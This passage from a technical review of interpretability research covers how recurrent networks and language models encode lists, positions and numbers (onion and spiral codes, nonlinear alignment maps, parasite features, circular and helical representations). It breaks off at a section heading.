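As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, and accuracy fell to 21%. Taken literally, this makes the formula s = *j* + (*g* + *b*), so the scale still changes with position. The result therefore supports a curved decay over a straight line, but the control does not test a constant scale.

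### Probes and the role of feedback

Csordás and colleagues also trained probes to read the list from the final hidden state. Like the toy model, the onion probe classifies the dominant token, subtracts that token's scaled embedding, and repeats. The other probes include a linear probe, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a small nonlinear network), and a GRU that outputs the list without receiving its earlier outputs as input.

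For comparison, they trained a second set of networks that received only blank tokens in the second phase instead of their own outputs. The table gives the results for networks with 64 units.

| 64-unit networks | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MLP probe | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| GRU probe that does not see its outputs | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Onion probe | 0.97 | 0.96 |
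| Single-token subspace swap | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Bigram subspace swap | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Onion edit | 0.87 | 0.41 |

The second column shows that DAS can find linear subspaces in a state of only 64 numbers, so a general weakness on small networks does not explain its failure in the first column. The 48-unit networks do not support the same conclusion, because without feedback they solved the task less well and no intervention on them scored above 0.24.

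The GRU probe decoded a quarter of the lists without feedback, so Csordás and colleagues go too far in saying that an onion code is impossible to decode without it. The state contains the information, and a nonlinear probe with enough layers could in principle do the peeling internally.

The comparison also weakens their explanation of why the small networks learn onion codes. They argue that a linear code needs a separate direction for every combination of token and position. That would be 30 × 9 = 270 directions (they give 300) in a 64-dimensional space, whereas an onion code needs only 30. But without feedback, networks of the same size repeated almost every list using a code that bigram swaps could manipulate, so a linear code does fit into 64 numbers. Perhaps feedback makes the onion code easier to learn.

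### Whether the onion code is linear after all

The toy state is a sum of vectors, so the onion code is written linearly and only reading it requires a nonlinear operation, as with the digit code in the previous section. The onion code therefore meets the first of Chris Olah's two conditions in the Anthropic update, that features combine by addition.

The onion code fails the second condition, that scaling a vector changes only the feature's intensity. Multiplying 0.4*a*, the vector for "*a* in second place", by 0.4 gives 0.16*a*, the vector for "*a* in third place". Olah also considered requiring that features be almost linearly readable, and the linear probe's score of 0.01 suggests that the onion code fails this too. Whether the code counts as a linear representation therefore depends on the definition, but subspace swaps fail on it regardless.

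In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed tensor product representations as a way for vectors to store structured data. Each item (a filler) and each position (a role) has its own vector, and the representation is the sum of the fillers, each multiplied by its role. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that a linear procedure can recover the fillers exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent. The toy model's roles are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16, which are multiples of each other and therefore not linearly independent, so exact linear recovery is not guaranteed.

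McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks, including GRUs trained to reverse lists of letters, learn such representations without being designed to. In the networks they studied, replacing the activation vector with a fitted sum of filler–role products changed the outputs little or not at all. This is strong evidence that networks store such structures additively. Additivity alone doesn't guarantee that a subspace swap can isolate one position, because that also depends on the role vectors.

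### How much the onion edit can establish

A subspace swap overwrites part of the base without using its previous contents. The onion edit must subtract the old token, which the experimenter knows from the input. An intervention that requires the current value of a variable may seem like weak evidence that the network stores that variable.

Csordás and colleagues answer this by combining the edit with the onion probe. They use the probe to decode the list from the state, then write the state as a sum of the list's embeddings and a remainder. They can then replace one embedding with the source's and add everything up again. This is algebraically the same edit, but because the probe is about 97% accurate, they can usually decode the old token from the state itself.

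They acknowledge one remaining difference from a linear swap. A linear swap inserts activations that the network produced on the source input, while the onion edit inserts an embedding that the experimenter trained. The trained embedding might affect the output in a way that ordinary activations do not. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since the same 30 embeddings have to work at all nine positions, whatever the other tokens are.

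A more serious problem is that the onion edit also works on the large networks. At 1,024 units it scored 0.94, although single-token swaps show that those networks have a separate linear subspace for each position. A successful onion edit therefore does not by itself show that a network uses an onion code.

The reason is that each channel in the formula has its own parameters, which lets the edit imitate separate subspaces. For example, with lists of two tokens and *g* = 0, a channel with β = −1 and *b* = 2 has a scale of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. A channel with β = 1 and *b* = −1 has the opposite scales. The two channels therefore store the two tokens separately, which is a linear code. With nine positions, the formula cannot switch a channel on for just one of them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many channels with different decay rates can approximate this, because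 the gates in the large networks also close in order.

At 64 units, linear swaps and linear probes fail, the onion edit and the onion probe work, and all the gates close at the same time. Together, these results support an onion code. At 128 units the evidence is mixed, because bigram swaps score 0.54 and linear probes 0.31. Those networks may use something between the two codes.

### From random symbols to English words

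Csordás and colleagues suspected that LSTMs would learn similar codes. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested an LSTM that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, spelled as phonemes (speech sounds). It had 128 hidden units, and its two state vectors together held 256 numbers.

They first measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change shrank from one position to the next, as an onion code predicts. It stayed flat in three untrained networks with the same architecture, so the network learned this decay. The same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions but in almost perpendicular directions at distant ones, whereas in a pure onion code the direction would be constant.

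Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which position affects both scale and direction. Their spiral edit has the same additive form as the onion edit, but rotates the vector of scales by an angle that grows with position. They compared the two edits with subspace swaps that assigned a subspace to each position or to each pair of neighbouring positions. They counted an edit as successful only if the whole output was correct.

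| Change | Single-position swap | Two-position swap | Onion edit | Spiral edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to pseudoword | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Pseudoword to real word | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Real word to real word | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first row resembles the results for small GRUs, but the last row is quite different. An experimenter would report a partly successful linear code after testing only pairs of real words, but no linear code after testing only pseudowords. When the target is a real word, the rest of the network may turn a rough edit into a correct output, because it was trained to produce real words. The accuracy of the spiral edit also depended on the type of pseudoword, rising from 0.72 to 0.87 when Momeni and colleagues excluded pseudowords containing three-phoneme sequences that never occurred in training.

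The evidence for the exact form of the spiral is weaker than the evidence for a changing direction. Adding rotation to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. An edit with no fixed formula for how the scales change with position reached 0.78. A straight-line scale did as well as the onion formula, so this network provides no particular support for exponential decay.

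The rotation may connect the onion code to the linear codes of larger networks. If a phoneme's direction rotated far enough between positions, each position could have its own subspace, and a linear swap would work. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the rotation increases with network size. They studied only one trained network, so it is not yet clear how common the spiral is.

They also looked for the same pattern in recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine epilepsy patients listening to sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next became smaller later in a word, with a rank correlation of −0.38. The trend remained when they compared phonemes of similar predictability. This fits both the onion and the spiral codes but does not show that the brain uses response size to keep track of position. The data were too sparse to test for rotation.

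### Magnitude codes in transformers

Nobody appears to have demonstrated an onion code in a transformer. The table of representations in Lee and colleagues' survey lists the GRU result as the only case of its kind. Researchers have mostly tested a different idea, that the length of an activation vector shows a token's position.

A code based on total length and an onion code need separate tests. In an onion code, several items share one vector, and the code depends on their relative scale. Dividing the toy state (0.4, 1.16, 0) by its length shrinks the nonzero entries but leaves *b* the largest. The normalisation steps in a transformer would therefore remove a code based on total length but could leave an onion code readable. Finding no relation between length and position doesn't rule out an onion code.

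The overall length of a vector can indicate its position in an untrained transformer. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) analysed models that receive no explicit information about token order. With random initial weights, attention is spread almost evenly over the preceding tokens. The output at position *m* is then roughly an average of *m* vectors, so its variance falls as *m* grows. In trained models, however, *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) found that vector lengths were generally a worse guide to position than the similarity between nearby vectors.

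*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) comes closer to testing how a transformer writes position. It examined attention heads that compute position and write it into new directions, where later layers read it. The magnitude of these heads' outputs correlated only weakly with position, at most 0.31 in absolute value. Position instead followed a smooth curve in a two-dimensional plane, so an intervention that swaps the whole plane can change the encoded position.

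Length can still matter for other purposes. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) rescaled or rotated the activation vectors of Pythia-410M, a small language model, moving them the same distance each way. At the smallest distance, rotation increased the model's prediction error 43 times as much as rescaling did. But at a larger distance, rescaling lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotation. In another model, TinyLlama, rescaling harmed prediction more than small rotations did. Rescaling a whole vector preserves the ratios between the items in it, so these experiments do not test for an onion code.

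Onion codes may be less useful in transformers. A transformer can attend to the stored vectors of earlier tokens, so it does not have to compress a whole list into one state. An onion code also lets a network read items only in order, from the outside in, which suits repeating or reversing a list but not looking up an arbitrary item. But Csordás and colleagues note that large language models must fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, which could favour other compressed codes.

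### State space models and other recurrent networks

State space models such as Mamba are a more natural place to look because, like GRUs, they carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. In the simplest version, the state shrinks by a constant factor before each new token is added. With a factor of 0.4, three tokens give h = 0.16x₁ + 0.4x₂ + x₃. This is an onion code in which the latest token has the largest scale, so peeling it would return the list in reverse. For peeling to return the list in its original order, the first token must have the largest scale, which the GRUs achieved by gradually closing their gates.

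A recurrent network can also separate old items from new ones by direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments in which small recurrent networks had to recall an input from a fixed number of steps earlier. In a linear recurrence, each step applies the same linear map to everything already in the state, so an input's direction can change as it ages. If the output passes through a ReLU, an item of the wrong age causes no interference on its own if it points away from the direction being read. An item's age can then determine both its scale and its direction, as in the spiral code.

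The existing evidence on Mamba comes from other tasks. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied models that had to recall the value paired with a given key. Projecting their seemingly uninterpretable hidden state back onto the vocabulary approximately recovered the stored pairs. That suggests a linear compression scheme, which makes sense for a task where the model may have to retrieve any pair. *Retrievit* (2026) found that the embeddings of position tokens in state space models lie along a spiral, with neighbouring positions next to each other. These embeddings represent individual tokens, so their arrangement does not show how a hidden state stores a list. A direct test would compare subspace swaps with onion edits in a state space model trained to repeat or reverse lists.

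Scale can also change when a network retrieves an item. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) trained recurrent networks to remember two points on a circle and output them in order. The geometry stayed stable during the delay, but during retrieval the networks compressed the representation of the point they did not yet need to output. Scale here separates the item needed now from the one needed later, whereas an onion code sets each item's scale when the network stores it.

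Peeling is also used to find features. An ordinary SAE selects its features in a single step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which cites the onion result as part of its motivation, introduces an SAE that selects the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Each step is linear, but the remainder depends on the earlier selections, so the method can find features that no single linear readout can. It would still need a change to decode the toy state for *b a b*, because with the three embeddings as its dictionary, it would assign 1.16 to *b* and subtract all of it, removing the first and third tokens together. The onion probe avoids this by subtracting only the current position's scale.

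## Controlled experiment: nonlinear alignment maps on trained and untrained networks

The onion edit worked on small recurrent networks because Csordás and colleagues had guessed the form of the code from the gates. When nobody can guess the form, a researcher can search for it by training a flexible alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues tested how much we can infer from such a map's success. They trained nonlinear maps on networks that had learned a task, networks that had failed to learn it, and networks with random weights, and the maps often succeeded on all three.

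### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem that some invertible map aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for its task rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. This is true of text and digital images.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation vector, so the network never loses information about its input.
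3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail because some language models have tokens that are never the most likely output, whatever the activation vector. This seems to matter little in practice.

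The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can behave like a lookup table. It can give every input a unique value in every coordinate, so swapping some coordinates between two different inputs creates a combination that no ordinary input has. Because the map is unrestricted, its inverse can send this combination to any activation vector that makes the network give the desired answer.

The same freedom exists in a network that cannot do the task, because IIA measures accuracy only on the swaps. The fifth assumption is there because the network must also match the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

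### Three kinds of map

Sutter and colleagues compared three maps: the identity map, with a greedy search to pick the neurons to swap; an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS; and a reversible network, or RevNet. A RevNet splits the activation vector into two halves, *u* and *v*, and computes in each layer

u′ = u + F(v) and v′ = v + G(u′).

F and G are small neural networks. One can undo the layer by computing *v* = *v*′ − G(*u*′) and then *u* = *u*′ − F(*v*), so the map is invertible for any F and G. Adding layers or widening F and G makes the map more flexible.

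### Hierarchical equality

The first task was hierarchical equality, in a network with three layers of 16 neurons. IIA for the two-equalities algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps, as in the original DAS experiments, but stayed near 100% in every layer with a ten-layer RevNet as the alignment map.

Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible map, a RevNet, passed 80% IIA in the best of five runs, compared with 50% for guessing. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

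IIA stayed near 50% under all three maps when the hypothesised variable was the identity of the first object, which seems to contradict the theorem. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the RevNet's limited capacity. It exceeded 99% on its training data with 1,000 examples but could not pass 55% with 1.28 million. The activations still encoded the first object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs shared an activation vector. But inputs that agreed on both equalities could be only about 0.0003 apart in the third layer, compared with at least 0.015 for inputs that disagreed on one. A flexible map can therefore also give a false negative when it lacks the capacity to separate such close activations.

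### What the drop in the third layer means

The linear map's failure in the third layer has two possible explanations. The network may still encode the two equalities there in a nonlinear form, which would make the failure a false negative. Or the network may already have compared them, in which case the failure is correct and the RevNet repeats the comparison. Both explanations predict a low linear IIA and a high nonlinear IIA, so these scores can't be used to distinguish between them.

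In the network Sutter and colleagues define, only a linear map lies between the third layer and the output scores. After a subspace swap at that layer, the score for True minus the score for False is therefore a sum *f* + *g*, where *f* depends only on the base input and *g* only on the source input.

Suppose the swap replaces the left equality. Let *f*₁ and *f*₀ be the base's contributions when its right pair is equal and unequal, respectively, and define *g*₁ and *g*₀ the same way for the source's left pair. The network should answer True when the two truth values match, so *f*₁ + *g*₁ and *f*₀ + *g*₀ must be positive, while *f*₁ + *g*₀ and *f*₀ + *g*₁ must be negative. This is impossible because both pairs of sums have the same total. A linear swap can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75% when they are equally common.

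A linear readout cannot compare two truth values, so the network must have compared the equalities by this layer. Traces of the separate equalities may remain, but nothing downstream combines them. The linear swap was therefore bound to fail here, however the network stores the equalities, and the RevNet's success looks like a false positive.

This argument works only because so little of the network follows the third layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that, in general, even exact agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable.

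### Networks built to run a known algorithm

A cleaner test starts with a network whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues did this with a task that has two natural solutions. The input contains three pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match in the middle pair and in at least one outer pair. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks for each outer pair whether the objects match in both that pair and the middle pair, then returns True if either check succeeds. The other, And-Or, checks the middle pair once and separately checks whether the objects match in either outer pair.

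They trained one network to hold the variables of And-Or-And in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to hold those of And-Or. The table shows approximate IIA in that layer.

| Network trained to run | Map | IIA for And-Or-And | IIA for And-Or |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| And-Or-And | RevNet | near 1.00 | near 1.00 |
| And-Or | Linear | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| And-Or | RevNet | 1.00 | 1.00 |

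In both cases, the linear map identified the right algorithm, while the RevNet accepted both algorithms. This is the paper's most direct evidence of false positives. It is less informative about false negatives, because the training put the variables in individual neurons, where a linear map could easily find them.

### Language models that cannot do the task

The second main task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the name order is ABAB or ABBA. The order in this example is ABBA, so changing the variable to ABAB should change the answer to "Kristi".

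Sutter and colleagues used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and swapped half of the coordinates in a middle layer. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but RevNets aligned the algorithm with all four. They also aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models were harder to align after training than before.

The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet reached close to 100% IIA at every checkpoint, including step 0, so its IIA did not show when the model learned anything. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Linear IIA followed the model's accuracy most closely and approached 100% only in the fully trained model.

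Sutter and colleagues felt this pattern favoured a linear code, but they could not formalise this intuition. Linear IIA also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

### Learning a map and generalising from it

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that gradient descent can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, so a held-out test set might expose a false alignment.

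All scores in the main experiments come from held-out data, but the language-model test held out only sentences, so the same names appeared in training and testing. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on names absent from the map's training data, they could no longer align the untrained network. On the trained network, the nonlinear map, a RevNet, still reached 100%, and the linear map scored reasonably high.

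In their discussion section, they say more broadly that the map fails to generalise to new names, but the detailed results show this only for the random network. The test therefore separated a network that could do the task from one that could not. It seems likely that the map for the random network had learned facts about particular names, while the map for the trained network could use something the model computes for any name. The evidence comes from one task and one layer.

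### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

One response to these results is to go back to linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they knew of no variable that a pretrained language model had been shown to represent nonlinearly. But they note that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

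Parasite features show that the neuroscientists' worry applies to language models. The gender neuron thought experiment showed how a linear map can connect a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) proves when this is possible.

Along the first direction, the inputs must form two groups, one above δ and the other below −δ. Along the second, moving past *t* or −*t* must fix the output one way or the other. If the directions are perpendicular, the map can read the difference between source and base along the first, multiply it by a factor λ, and add the result along the second. Two requirements limit λ:

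- A swap between groups must push the base past the threshold from wherever it starts. This requires 2δλ > *m* + *t*, where *m* is the largest distance from zero that ordinary activations reach along the second direction.
- A swap within a group must leave the output unchanged. This requires *s*λ < *e*, where *s* is the spread of a group along the first direction and *e* is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and a threshold.

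For example, if δ = 1, *m* = 3, *t* = 1, *s* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, any λ between 2 and 2.5 works. A rotation cannot amplify the difference, so the corresponding theorem for rotations requires δ to exceed *m* + *t*, which is 4 here. It also requires the groups to be compact along both directions. Neither theorem requires the network itself to connect the two directions.

### Parasites in language models

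To find parasites, Sutter and colleagues trained a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two coordinates, and swapped one of them. In the first task, the gender of a singular subject had to control whether the next verb was singular or plural. The map produced strong effects in Pythia-1B, although no competent model of English should work this way.

They repeated the test on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the new map multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 in its best layer, compared with about 8 for a pure rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both maps multiplied the odds by about 12, perhaps because rotations find parasites in that model too.

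The second task is more troubling because a researcher might reasonably propose its variable. In two-digit addition, a carry variable records whether the ones digits sum to more than 9. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, swapping in the source's carry value should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of such additions correctly, but rotations had failed to find the carry. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, so it appears to have discovered a variable that DAS had missed.

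Sutter and colleagues then trained the map to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9. The map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. No sensible addition algorithm has a carry that adds 3, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model computes a carry this way.

Two further checks support this conclusion. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Sutter and colleagues also moved activations to points across the plane and recorded the outputs. For the carry, one diagonal separated the inputs and the perpendicular diagonal controlled the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their usual outputs.

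Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the carry may still exist in some nonlinear form. Their result undermines one apparent discovery of it but does not explain why rotations failed.

### Controls for a successful map

A high IIA from a nonlinear map should at least be compared with the IIA from the same kind of map trained, with the same data and effort, on an untrained, randomly initialized copy of the network. Like the selectivity measure that Hewitt and Liang proposed for probes, this comparison estimates how much of the score the map can produce by itself. The test inputs should contain words or objects that were not in the map's training data. Without new names, the Pythia comparison would have shown no difference between the random and trained models.

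The random score is only an approximate baseline, because training changes the geometry of the activations as well as what the network computes. The optimisation can also fail. In one of five further training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues could not align the algorithm even though the model had learned the task. For a random 31-million-parameter model, the map's loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly. A poor score on the random network is therefore convincing only after several attempts with different settings.

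Comparison with a random network may also fail to expose a parasite, because training probably creates the direction that controls the output. Testing on new words doesn't reliably expose one either. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama-3.1-8B that used the topic of a review, food or entertainment, to control whether the model called the review positive or negative. The map still multiplied the odds of the intended label by 37 on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data.

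To detect parasites, the researcher can give the map a false target, such as a rival algorithm or a carry that adds 3. If the map succeeds on it too, its success on the original hypothesis is weak evidence about the network. If the map fails on the false target, the original hypothesis is more credible, but only relative to the false targets tried.

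## Observation: circles, helices and other curves in language models

Researchers can look for a curved code without intervening, by examining the activation vectors a model produces on ordinary text. This also helps them decide how many dimensions to swap in a subspace intervention. Language models contain both circles that lie in a plane, which need a two-dimensional swap, and codes that wind through eight dimensions, which need an eight-dimensional swap.

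### Finding circles with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary consists of single directions, so it has no entry for a whole circle. Engels and colleagues reasoned that a large SAE would instead learn many directions spread around the circle, because the sparsity penalty discourages it from using the same two directions for every point. When they trained a toy SAE with ten directions on points from one circle, it did exactly that. Neighbouring directions on a circle have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them), which suggested a way to search real models:

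1. Cluster the SAE's directions by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, reconstruct activation vectors from that cluster's directions alone, skipping inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Project the reconstructions onto pairs of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) and score each cloud of points for irreducibility.

An irreducible feature should score high on the separability index, which is measured in bits of mutual information, and low on the mixture index.

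Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 SAE directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. Three showed clear circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. The weekday cluster had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Seven equally common days at the exact corners of a heptagon would score 1.95 bits and 0.29, so the real cluster is much blurrier than an ideal circle. This may be partly because the points vary in intensity as well as in day. Intensity sets the radius, so the shape is closer to a cone, and the circle appears in the second and third principal components.

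The indices only narrow the search. One combination of the two ranked the weekday cluster 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. Another combination ranked the months 105th. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether they had failed to interpret other high-scoring clusters or whether few interpretable circles exist.

In Mistral 7B, they used a simpler method on the 65,536 directions of a layer 8 SAE. They linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and found circles for days and months again, but no other clear case. Some intermediate concepts fell in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

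Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom question whether the SAE's weekday directions match the model's own features. SAEs tend to give each item its own direction, while the model might represent the days as combinations of shared components. But the circle does not depend on the SAE. It also appears in the top two principal components of the raw activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, at many but not all layers, on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

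### Numbers on a helix

Whole numbers have a size and a last digit that repeats every ten. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found signs of both in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They collected its activation vectors for whole numbers up to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different periods. The transform had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component of the activations rose almost linearly for numbers below 100, then jumped at 100, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers differently.

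They proposed that the activation vector for a number *a* is *C* · B(*a*), where

B(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*₁), sin(2π*a*/*T*₁), cos(2π*a*/*T*₂), sin(2π*a*/*T*₂), …]

and the matrix *C* maps this short list to the activation vector. With one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which goes round a circle as it climbs. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the list has nine entries. For 37, the period-10 angle is 3.7 turns, which leaves 0.7 of a turn, or 252 degrees. Its cosine is −0.31 and its sine is −0.95. The table gives the full code for 37 and two other numbers.

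| Part of the code | 37 | 38 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear term | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.73, 0.68) | (−0.98, 0.19) |

The short periods distinguish 37 from 38, which are close in size, while the linear term and the period-100 pair distinguish 37 from 47. The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the code occupies eight dimensions.

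Swapping all eight would replace one number with another, but swapping fewer can produce a contradiction. For example, if the base is 37 and the source is 52, swapping only the period-10 plane gives a vector whose period-10 angle indicates a last digit of 2, while its period-2 coordinate still indicates an odd number.

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted helices to the activation vectors for numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly add 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of pairs of numbers below 100. They mainly tested the fit by replacing the first number's activation vector in an addition prompt with the fitted vector for a different number, and measuring how much the logit of the new sum rose. (A logit is the model's score for a token before conversion to a probability.) In GPT-J's best layer, the helix raised this logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector, 6.13 for nine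 principal components and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

The helix is probably only part of how language models represent numbers. It did worse than principal components when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve *x* − *a* = 0. The list of periods also depends partly on researchers' choices. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a period-2 peak when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, and they included period 100 partly because people count in base 10. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues could also recover periods 20 and 50.

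A model may need circles as well as a line because a line can track a number's size almost perfectly and still be too imprecise for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, meaning that it accounted for 99.7% of the variance. When they added numbers by adding positions along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80%.

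### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers differ from the correct sum by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct sum is 833, for example, it is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. This suggested that the model stores digits separately.

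To test this, they trained a circular probe for each digit. The probe is a linear map to two coordinates, trained so that the digit *d* lands at an angle of 36*d* degrees. For 37, the tens probe should give 108 degrees and the units probe 252. On numbers held out of training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A single circular probe for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time, and probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%. Mistral uses a separate token for each digit, but Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so tokenisation alone does not explain the result. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also found a circular layout of digits in a model's deeper layers.

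All numbers from 30 to 39 would share one point on a separate circle for the tens digit, but they spread from 108 to 140.4 degrees on the helix's period-100 circle. The probe cannot distinguish these two codes, because a linear map can rotate the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, which places the thirties within 16.2 degrees of the target for 3. The targets are 36 degrees apart, so the probe would still read every tens digit correctly from the period-100 circle.

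Levy and Geva moved a digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit and wrap around after 9. The model's output changed exactly as predicted for 10–15% of numbers, and about half of the results were close. A comparable linear edit succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the output, but the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

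### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

Engels and colleagues' search assumes that an SAE divides a circle into directions that a clustering program can put back together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. At layer 19, they found curves for temperature, age and days of the week. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. They call such shapes manifolds but admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

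An SAE could *capture* a curve with a small, fixed group of directions that are active for every point, or *tile* it with directions that each respond to one stretch. SAE activations cannot be negative, so two directions can represent only points in the wedge between them. Capturing a circle therefore takes more than two directions, unless the SAE also shifts the circle's centre.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found a mixture of capture and tiling, which they call dilution. They rebuilt each shape from a growing number of SAE features, each time adding the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so no small group of features held the whole curve. For calendar years, even the ten most important features overlapped. Some were active once every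 ten years, for a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

If many different tilings can represent the same curve, two SAEs trained on the same model may learn different features for it. The features for one curve may also have low cosine similarity to each other. For example, seven directions spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours. This is above the 0.5 threshold that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral, so the neighbours stay linked. With five directions, the similarity falls to 0.31, and none of the features are linked.

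Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped features by when they are active. They used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ).

Here *s*ᵢ is +1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if not, and *h*ᵢ accounts for how often it is active. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features tend to be active together or separately, after controlling for the other features. Features that capture a curve together have positive couplings, while features that tile different parts of it, such as one for Monday and one for Thursday, have negative ones. Strong couplings of either sign can therefore indicate that features belong to the same curve.

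In a test with three features each for days, colours and temperature, these couplings clearly separated the three groups, while cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, how often one feature is active given that another is, worked about as well. The Ising method recovered temperature, colours and political bias when applied to a whole SAE without labels, and it found an unexpected curve for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several unrelated things make the groups less distinct.

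### How training data can produce a circle

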